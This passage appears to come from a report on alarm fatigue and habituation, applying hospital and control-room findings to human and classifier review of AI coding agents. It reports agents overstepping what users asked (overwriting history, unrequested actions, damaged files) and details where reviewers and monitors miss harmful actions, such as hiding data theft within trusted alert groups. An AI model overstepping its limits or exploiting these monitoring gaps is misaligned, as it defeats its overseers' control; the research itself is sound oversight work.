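| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: median response | Ward: 90% answered within |
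|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, and only the slowest responses got slower. The intensive care figure for 80 or more alarms comes from only 27 responses, and the statistical model showed no significant difference between the two groups with the most alarms in either unit.

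Bonafide and colleagues presented this as consistent with alarm fatigue, but it is equally consistent with mistrust. They counted earlier alarms from the same patient, and a nurse who has seen 80 pointless alarms from one child in a few hours has good reason to think the next one will be pointless too. Ward nurses could not easily check from a distance, because the text message sent to their phones gave only the room number and the word "monitor". The researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were.

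A larger study followed at the same hospital, filming 100 patients and 38 nurses over 551 hours (Children's Hospital of Philadelphia). HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports 11,745 alarms, of which the researchers judged 50 critical. Nurses answered those 50 in about a minute on average, while the median for all alarms was 10.4 minutes. The nurses were evidently still hearing the alarms and sorting them well. Fifty critical alarms are too few to show how often a nurse would miss one altogether, since even a perfect record on 50 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%.

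The researchers suggested that years of exposure to pointless alarms may slow nurses' responses more than alarms from the past few hours do. HealthDay's headline presented this tentative conclusion as firm. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* adds that the number of patients per nurse also mattered, which suggests that nurses were short of time.

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues studied which alarms nurses answer first in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit (*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, 2017). They monitored ten premature infants for a total of 99 days, during which the infants' equipment raised 5,967 critical alarms. Cameras in the rooms recorded 5,451 of them. When no nurse was in the room, one came within 90 seconds for 26% of alarms. Compared with low blood oxygen alarms, the odds of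 a response were about one and a half times as high for slow heartbeat alarms and about a third as high for ventilator alarms. The odds rose by 15% for every extra 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Nurses also came faster to unstable infants and more slowly to those with chronic illness.

Nurses were not clearly less responsive to the infants whose monitors sounded most, as we would expect if the number of alarms drove these responses. They came within 90 seconds for 12% of alarms from the infant with the most alarms (1,573 in 279 hours) and for 8% from the infant with the fewest (75 in 126 hours). Ten infants are too few to settle whether the number of alarms affects how nurses respond, and the infants' illnesses differed.

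A nurse who doesn't go to the room may also have checked the alarm already. The nurses in this unit carried handheld devices that received every critical alarm, and they could look at a central screen. The typical low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds, so it had usually stopped before anyone could reach the room. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) describes another children's ward where nurses did not respond to 67% of alarms, frequently because they saw no need for further assessment or treatment.

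The most direct evidence on volume comes from the Swedish emergency departments, where Johansson and colleagues compared the time staff took to confirm an alarm at the monitor with the total number of alarms that hour. The median was 11 seconds for severe alarms and 132 seconds for less severe ones. Confirmation took one second longer for every 128 extra alarms an hour when the alarm was severe, and for every 4.8 extra alarms when it was less severe. Technical alarms alone rose from about 100 an hour at 5 in the morning to about 350 in the afternoon. An increase of 250 alarms an hour would add about two seconds to the response to a severe alarm and about 52 seconds to the response to a less severe one.

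Staff in these departments seem to have protected the urgent responses and let the others wait. But the researchers could not tell which alarms were true, and staff can press a button to confirm an alarm without assessing the patient. The researchers also interviewed 20 staff and found that nobody had clear responsibility for the alarms. A physician with ten years' experience said that when the nurse was away, others might not react because they thought the beeping was somebody else's problem.

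### What nurses say about themselves

Questionnaire studies suggest worse effects than video studies do. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies published between 2015 and 2025. In one, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. In another, 75% said alarms added to their physical exhaustion, and 86.9% said alarms interfered with their work. The review included studies regardless of quality.

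These answers are good evidence that alarms make the work unpleasant, which matters in itself. They are weaker evidence about patients' safety, because a nurse who ignores a false alarm and a nurse who ignores a real one can both truthfully give the same answer. Questions that use the words "alarm fatigue" can also lead people to blame alarms for behaviour that may have other causes.

*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If alarm fatigue simply built up with the number of alarms heard, nurses who worked more days should have scored higher. But days worked are only a rough measure of alarms heard, and with so few nurses, the survey could easily have missed a modest difference.

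Joshi and colleagues questioned the nurses in the Dutch unit and filmed the rooms. Most of the 56 nurses considered critical alarms clinically relevant and did not think they received more alarms than they could handle, but only 23% said that they went to the room immediately. In their answers, which matched the recordings quite well, the nurses described choosing which alarms to answer.

### Tired operators

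The word "fatigue" suggests tiredness, and psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested the effect of lost sleep separately in 2011. Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system, once during the day and once between 4 and 8 in the morning after more than 20 hours awake. When something broke, an alarm came on and an automated aid offered a diagnosis, which the students could check against the system's readings before ordering a repair.

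The sleepy students were more careful. At night they looked at 97% of the readings needed to check a diagnosis, compared with 92% by day, and spent about three seconds longer before ordering a repair. Late in the second session, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who received it by day accepted it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night. At night, though, the students reported more effort and responded more slowly on a secondary task.

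The psychologists' explanation was that people who know they are impaired compensate by concentrating on what matters most. They thought this might hold only when the workload is fairly light, as it was in their experiment, with six faults in each 40-minute block. They had also warned the students that the aid could be wrong. The experiment shows that a night without sleep does not always make people neglect their checks, but the effect of sleep loss on someone who faces an alarm every few minutes remains untested.

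In the Philadelphia video study, nurses' response times rose by 15% with every hour of a shift, according to HealthExec. If that increase compounds, responses would take about three times as long after eight hours. But unfinished tasks also pile up during a shift, so it is unclear from this figure whether the nurses slowed down because they were tired or because they had fallen behind on other work.

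### Control rooms and security desks

On 24 July 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. An electrical storm had disrupted the plant that morning, and for about five hours the operators tried to steady it while liquid accumulated in a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, though the control system showed it as open. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, according to the official investigation by Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

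That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, a burst that engineers call an alarm flood. Nobody could have read them all, so mistrust or desensitisation isn't needed to explain why the operators missed the important ones. The investigators found that there were too many alarms, that the plant's designers had ranked them badly, and that the displays did not help the operators get an overall view of what was happening.

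The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, later issued guidance on how many alarms an operator should get. During steady operation, an average of one every ten minutes is very likely acceptable, one every five minutes is manageable, and more than one a minute is very likely unacceptable. After a major upset, up to ten in the first ten minutes should be manageable. These are working rules, and researchers have not established that human performance breaks down at these rates. Under this guidance, a nurse who hears an alarm every four minutes exceeds the manageable rate, even before counting other work.

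Security analysts, who watch for intrusions into computer networks, have a similar complaint. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The analysts described huge numbers of false alarms, but most of these were "benign triggers", in which the detection rule had fired correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running an unusual program. Recognising a legitimate explanation took knowledge of the organisation that the alerts did not contain. These alerts are non-actionable in the terms used earlier, but analysts must check each one to find that out. The study relied on analysts' own accounts, so it did not measure how many real intrusions they missed.

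Reviewers of AI agents are in a similar position because an alert about a harmless download can look the same as one about stolen data until someone reads the record.

### How many alerts one person can check

Lack of time is the simplest of the four explanations. The monitor in the earlier example sends the reviewer 109 alerts, 9 of them real. If they all arrive in one day, reviewing them takes about 5.5 hours at 3 minutes each. At 6 minutes each, it takes about 11 hours, longer than an eight-hour workday.

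Someone who spends 6 minutes on each alert gets through 80 of the day's 109 in eight hours. If they review alerts in random order, they will reach between 6 and 7 of the 9 real ones on average. Even a reviewer who never tired, grew cynical or made a mistake would therefore miss two or three harmful actions a day. Carrying unread alerts over to the next day does not help, because the backlog grows by 29 every day and amounts to almost two days' work by the end of the week.

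The reviewer can also hurry. Checking all 109 alerts in eight hours leaves at most 4.4 minutes for each on average, with no breaks or other duties. The looser threshold, which produced about 510 alerts, leaves less than a minute. People who work this fast may look as if they have stopped caring, when they are only trying to get through the alerts in the time they have.

Alarm volumes at AI companies are larger. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and reading them all at 6 minutes each would take 10,000 hours, a full week's work for 250 people. Layers of further AI programs therefore decide which few transcripts a person will see.

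The time hospital staff spend answering alarms has to come out of patient care. According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms, which is over four hours of a twelve-hour shift.

### When flagging more catches less

The models described so far assume that the reviewer's accuracy stays constant and only time is limited. Some recent models also assume that each review makes the next one less accurate.

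Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, build a system they call FALCON. It sorts images, such as tissue samples, and decides for each whether an AI classifier or a human expert should label it. Earlier systems of this kind assume that the expert is equally good all day. FALCON's simulated expert follows a curve with a short warm-up and then a decline. If ρ is the number of cases the expert has judged so far in the session, accuracy after the warm-up is:

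accuracy = *base* + (*peak* − *base*) ÷ (1 + e^(*k*(ρ − *m*)))

Here *peak* is the expert's best accuracy, *base* is the level it eventually falls to, *m* is the point at which half of the drop has happened, and *k* sets how steep the drop is. In one example, the expert starts at 90% accuracy and soon reaches nearly 100%. In a session of 100 cases, accuracy then falls to about 96% at case 20, 85% at case 38 and 73% at case 60. FALCON learns to save the expert for cases that are hard for the classifier, and to stop using the expert once the expert has become less reliable than the classifier.

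How much FALCON helps depends on how fast people tire. On one set of images, when the simulated expert declined rapidly, FALCON averaged about 72% accuracy across different levels of human involvement, compared with about 67% for the best rival method. When the expert hardly declined, the gap was less than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues took one of their fatigue curves from a 1997 study of real people, in which the rate of correct recalls among readers of breast X-rays fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive films. But they tested it on a simulated expert. In the model, every case is equally tiring, and people don't recover until the next session.

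Emre Turan applied the same idea to approvals of AI agents' actions in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using the 125 hand-labelled actions and the simulated reviewer described earlier. The reviewer is 100% reliable up to a fixed number of reviews, called the capacity. Each further review lowers its reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A dangerous action counts as let through if either the guard or the reviewer misses it.

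| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, sending the reviewer everything is less safe than sending about two-thirds. Turan states that this follows from the assumed curve and that nobody has fitted such a curve to real reviewers of AI agents.

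The earlier example shows where the result comes from when its reviewer is Turan's, with a capacity of 40, and the real alerts are spread evenly through the day. The table below adds a strict setting, at which the monitor catches 7 of the 10 harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.3% of the harmless ones.

| Monitor setting | Alerts | Real alerts | Real alerts the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|---|
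| Strict | 37 | 7 | 7 |
| Original | 109 | 9 | about 5.7 |
| Loose | about 510 | 10 | about 2.9 |

The loose monitor finds every harmful action, but the reviewer then stops fewer than three of them. If reliability falls by half a point per review instead of two points, the reviewer catches about 8 of the 9 real alerts at the original setting, which makes that setting better than the strict one. Which setting is better therefore depends on how fast reliability declines, and nobody has measured that for this kind of work. In the Berlin experiment, tired people took more care, which is a reason not to assume that the decline is steep.

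The loss also depends on the order in which the reviewer sees the alerts. The extra alerts do damage because many of them come before the real ones and use up the hours when the reviewer is most attentive. If the monitor's scores are informative and the alerts can wait, the reviewer can start with the highest scores, and the doubtful ones then do little harm. The reviewer can't do this when an agent stops and waits for approval, because each request has to be answered as it arrives.

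### Cutting and grouping alerts

Cutting pointless alarms should ease mistrust, tuning out and lack of time, and many projects have shown that hospitals can reduce these alarms. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier studies that cut heart-related alarms by 9% to 50% by adjusting alarm limits and better preparing the skin under the electrodes. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors sound for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, only when it starts and stops.

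A short delay before the alarm sounds can prevent even more alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* describes a newborn unit in Kenya where 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced about 490,000 of them, but it would also have delayed every real alarm. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers have linked spells of low oxygen longer than 60 seconds to death and disability in very premature infants, so the delay would use up half the time before that threshold.

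An alarm that stops by itself can still be useful. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that about two-thirds of the lower-priority oxygen alarms ended without anyone silencing them, but the records did not show whether the infant had recovered unaided or a nurse had turned up the oxygen.

Few studies have tested whether reducing the number of alarms improves responses. Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, ran an experiment with 30 nurses and nursing assistants in a hospital simulator. One group received 18 alarms at the monitor's default settings. The other received 11, after the researchers removed seven non-actionable alarms. Participants answered 68.9% of alarms at the default settings and 86.7% at the modified settings. The researchers attributed the difference to the lighter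 workload.

Much of that gain could come from having fewer alarms that needed no action, without any change in how participants behaved. Eight of the alarms in each group required action. If participants in both groups answered all eight and half of the rest, they would answer 13 of 18 alarms (72%) or 9.5 of 11 (86%), close to the reported rates. The researchers did not report responses to the actionable alarms separately, which would have settled the question. The drop in mistakes, from 9.5% to 2.6% of the alarms answered, is harder to explain this way. Participants also rated their workload about 9% lower.

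Grouping combines alarms with a common cause into one item without removing any. It suits alarm floods, where a single fault can set off dozens of alarms as its effects spread through a plant. It could also help people review alarms about agents. If 100 false alarms in a day came from five harmless repeated actions, such as fetching the same package, and the 9 real alarms each had a separate cause, the reviewer would face 14 items instead of 109. At 6 minutes each, reviewing them would take under an hour and a half instead of about 11 hours.

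The calculation assumes that the software never puts a real alert in a harmless group. If an agent sent stolen data to the same address it fetches packages from, the software could put that alert in a group the reviewer has learned to dismiss in one click. Designers can limit this risk by grouping alerts only when both the data sent and the destination match, but reviewers would then have more groups to read.

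## Approving by habit: repeated requests from AI agents

A coding agent that needs approval for each command may ask its user a hundred times in a day, and nearly all of the requests deserve approval. Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a signal or request through repetition. Unlike the cry-wolf effect, it does not depend on a judgement that most of the signals are false, so a person's attention can fade even while they still believe the signals matter.

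Unlike an alarm, an approval request is not a sign that anything is wrong. Approving is the normal answer, and it lets the work continue.

### How attention to repeated warnings fades

Most of the background research concerns computer security warnings. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation as an unconscious comparison. A person forms a mental model of a warning on first seeing it. If the next warning matches the model, the brain relies on the model and the person looks less closely at the screen. The paper distinguishes this from habit, a learned action that has become automatic, such as clicking "approve". Someone who answers an agent's requests all day may be subject to both.

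In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues report that brain scans showed a dramatic drop in activity in the visual areas after only the second exposure to a warning. Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people over a five-day working week. Attention fell within each session and recovered only partly overnight, so it also declined from day to day. In the eye-tracking data, the overnight recovery shrank as the week went on.

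They also tested warnings that changed appearance, for example by turning red, adding a symbol or jiggling. Attention to these faded more slowly. In a second experiment, people received permission warnings as they installed apps on their mobile devices over three weeks. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller for warnings that changed. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) puts the gain from changing the appearance at 20%.

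People who are used to seeing a message can also miss a change in its contents. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialogue box many times in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

Train drivers provide an older example. Britain's Automatic Warning System sounds a horn in the cab when a train approaches a signal that is not green, and applies the brakes unless the driver presses a button. The horn sounds the same for caution and stop signals, and drivers on busy lines cancel it repeatedly. Some drivers have cancelled it, apparently by reflex, and then passed a red signal.

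### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested the same kind of failure with requests from its coding agent, Claude Code (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

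Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automated classifier, a program that decides whether to block or allow each action. From the published counts one can work out how often the testers and the classifier agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

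Using the testers and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands the classifier missed and about 15% of those it blocked, so the ones it missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with habituation. But even early on, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so repetition within the session can't explain most of the misses. Some testers may have arrived already used to clicking through such prompts. Others may have thought, reasonably, that a command could do little harm in a test environment set up by somebody else.

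The fall is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between people who saw it early and others who saw it late, and doesn't track anyone's attention through a session. Someone who approves everything without reading will also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than a careful colleague, which could make the results for late prompts look worse even if no individual's attention declined. Anthropic does not give the number of testers behind either percentage.

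Anthropic used the study to support a product change. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans began in "auto mode", in which the classifier replaces most prompts. The company benefits when its agents run for longer without interruption, and it chose the task, the commands and the comparison. It also did not publish how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, modest design flaws could not account for a gap of 89% to 13.6%. The safest conclusion is that people who are busy with another task miss most dangerous requests, even obvious ones. It is less certain how much of that is due to repetition.

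### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many of them click through reflexively. The approval rate alone isn't enough to establish this, because a perfect reviewer in the earlier example would approve 99.9% of the requests.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work. The contrast with prompts suggests that people read plans more closely, but it doesn't show how many of the approved prompts they should have refused. Plans also come up less often and describe the whole approach in ordinary language, and users may reject them on grounds of taste as well as safety.

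Many users have stopped answering prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically allowed some shell commands (instructions typed directly to the operating system). Most of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, links 105 of them to problems with user review. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code that file contains. Because the analysis covers only reports of damage, it doesn't show how often the same settings did no harm. The reports do suggest that users may approve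 harmful actions because the prompt lacks the information a careful reader would need, even without repeated requests.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of which were unsafe. In one unsafe request, the agent asked to send an approved recipient a file it had built from data that the user had said must stay private. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

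| Prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

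People who saw the short prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though twelve decisions leave little room for habituation. Better information cut that share by more than half, though Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the last two rows is uncertain. The fuller prompts took about twice as long to answer. At 200 requests a day, the short prompts would take about 54 minutes and the best ones about 1 hour 50 minutes, which gives users a strong reason to stop reading the fuller prompts. Missing information cannot explain Anthropic's result, however, because the danger was visible in the text of the command.

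### Reviewers who approve more over time

Neither experiment followed the same people for long. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did, using records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review each other's changes. A reviewer can approve a proposed change, called a pull request, ask for revisions or just comment. The study took 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all over about seven months, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

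Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The rise was larger between the first and last tenths of the reviewers' histories, from 27.9% to 42.4%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

Yu and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The pull requests did not get smaller. A reviewer's own experience predicted approval, but the calendar date barely did. Reviewers also did not become more lenient in general, since the approval rate for pull requests written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. By June, reviewers were approving agents' pull requests about ten percentage points more often than people's.

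The researchers could not rule out the most important alternative explanation, that the agents' code got better. All four main agents in the data received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent, so the code they saw would have improved as they gained experience, regardless of the date.

Yu and colleagues make a weak argument that the fall in comments favours habituation. They reason that a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more often but inspect just as closely, yet it is sensible to check a supplier less once it has proved reliable. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and approvals probably come with fewer comments than other reviews do. If approvals carried no comments and every other review carried 1.4, the rise in approvals alone would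 take the average from 1.01 to about 0.81. That assumption is extreme, but it would explain nearly the whole decline without any change in how carefully reviewers read.

Response times are no easier to interpret. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time spent in the queue, and Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers were falling behind.

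### What developers say they do

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four per cent said they often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

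Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were about as likely as the rest to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). Careful code review may not carry over to requests partly because finished code stays available to inspect, while a request interrupts other work and concerns something that has not happened yet. However, developers who routinely inspected the line-by-line record of changes were more careful about four of the seven types of action.

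Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of any. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who give agents more freedom may simply see more go wrong, so the gap does not show that awareness makes people careless.

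Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved by default. But 76.6% said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

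Self-reports like these cannot measure habituation because, as Vance and colleagues point out, people may not notice it happening to them. A developer who believes they still read deletion requests carefully may be wrong. Wu and colleagues note that approval without close review can also be sensible when an action is familiar or low-risk. They leave for future research the hypothesis that developers look less closely as requests accumulate within a session.

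### Fading attention or earned trust

A rising approval rate could come from fading attention or from a justified belief that the agent is reliable. The two can occur together, and both lead people to read less. They differ in what should bring scrutiny back:

| What changes | If attention has faded | If the person has come to trust the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A night's rest | Scrutiny partly returns | No change |
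| The prompt looks different | Scrutiny returns for a while | Little change |
| The agent starts making more mistakes | The person keeps approving | Approvals fall once the person notices |
| The agent asks for an unusually risky action | The person approves it like the others | The person looks more closely |

For security warnings, the results on rest and appearance support the explanation that attention fades. Researchers have not published the same tests on requests from AI agents. The evidence on risky actions conflicts. The developers surveyed say they are selective, as people with earned trust would be, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. That result does not show that the testers' attention had faded, because people who have decided that prompts are not worth reading would also miss a dangerous one.

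A better experiment would control how many requests each person had already answered. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a quantity for this purpose, which they call the habituation effect:

habituation effect at time *t* = average outcome if people had the algorithm's help on every decision up to *t* − average outcome if they received it for the first time at *t*

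To measure how repeated exposure to algorithmic assistance changes people's behaviour, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people help throughout and others none, while the rest start or stop at staggered times. The groups being compared make their decisions at the same moment, so changes in the world or in the cases affect them equally. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 took account of behaviour changing with repeated exposure.

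Anthropic's test could be adapted by having half of the testers answer 50 prompts while the other half do the same work with software silently approving everything. Both halves would then get the same dangerous command. About 100 people in each half would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5% in the share who catch it. The experiment would show whether answering prompts makes people miss more. However, Wang and Baiocchi's definition covers every effect of exposure, including well-founded trust, so separating habit from trust would take a further variation, such as changing the look of the prompt or giving some testers an agent that makes visible mistakes.

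The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article about Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give it more freedom. But experienced users also interrupt it more often. According to the study's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who have used it for around 10 sessions interrupt in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%.

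Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users have simply stopped paying attention. But people who use a tool for hundreds of sessions are not a random sample of those who try it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching may protect the quality of the work better than it protects against a single harmful command, which can finish before anybody reacts.

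### Letting software answer the requests

If people miss most dangerous requests, a designer can have software decide on requests instead. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's version. The agent can read files and edit code within the project without a check, but most other actions go to a classifier. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reviews only what the first flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

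The classifier's first pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, and the second pass cut this to 0.4%. The two passes together let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work may not want it to overwrite the project's history.

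In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, a classifier that catches 89% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones would stop about 9 harmful actions and about 40 harmless ones. People who caught 13.6% of harmful actions would stop one or two and would have to answer every request. These rates come from different tests, so the comparison is only approximate. Willison points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through in the tester study.

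The response to a flagged request matters as much as the accuracy of the flag. In auto mode, the classifier blocks the action, and the agent usually looks for another way. A designer could instead send the 49 flagged requests to a person, expecting them to review a shorter list more carefully. Ting Yan tested something similar in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly about a trip.

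| How the requests were handled | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person answered every request | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approved 8 actions and sent 10 to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | about 40% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to people, so the share of prompts that people should have refused rose from 39% to 70%. People still blocked no more of the unrequested actions. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, along with three actions that the user needed. The rules did worst because people set most of them to "ask me" and then said yes when asked. People approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules.

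The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, too short to show what fewer prompts would do over weeks. A reasonable user might also welcome some of the unrequested actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved. Still, the experiment shows that sending a person fewer, better-chosen requests does not guarantee better answers, and that a person with the final say can override a correct flag.

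Anthropic reports that auto mode does better in real use too. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on how readily the safety systems flagged each kind of session, so they are not rates of harm across all use.

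Some organisations will still want a person to approve each action. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend rotation and deliberate pauses at important points. They argue that an agent's user cannot realistically pay close attention to every step while also doing a job. Rotation gives people a rest from the prompts, and research on security warnings suggests that rest helps somewhat, but none of these groups tested its remedies on people reviewing agents.

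With an automated check, users still make the decisions that depend on knowing what they want: they describe the task, approve or reject the plan, set limits on what the agent may touch, and judge the result. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. By then the user may have gone hours without a prompt, so habituation should be weaker, but they may have lost track of what the agent was doing. Anthropic has published no figures on how well people respond to these prompts.

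## Complacency: missing the errors of a system that is usually right

A user who has gone hours without a prompt is relying on the classifier to flag anything dangerous. This is usually safe because the classifier is usually right, but the user is poorly prepared when it fails. Psychologists use the term complacency when people check an automated system less than they should because it has been reliable. They use the term automation bias when people follow wrong automated advice, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

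Automation bias covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem that the system failed to flag. In a commission error, the person follows the system's wrong advice. For example, if a program that checks an agent's code passes a change that exposes customers' addresses, and the human reviewer accepts the change without spotting the leak, the reviewer has made an omission error. If the program wrongly blames a crash on the payment module, and the reviewer has that module rewritten, the reviewer has made a commission error.

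The boundary between complacency and automation bias is not sharp. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. But Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) point out in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that a person who accepts advice without checking it behaves much like one who has stopped monitoring, so the same inattention can cause both.

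### Competition for attention

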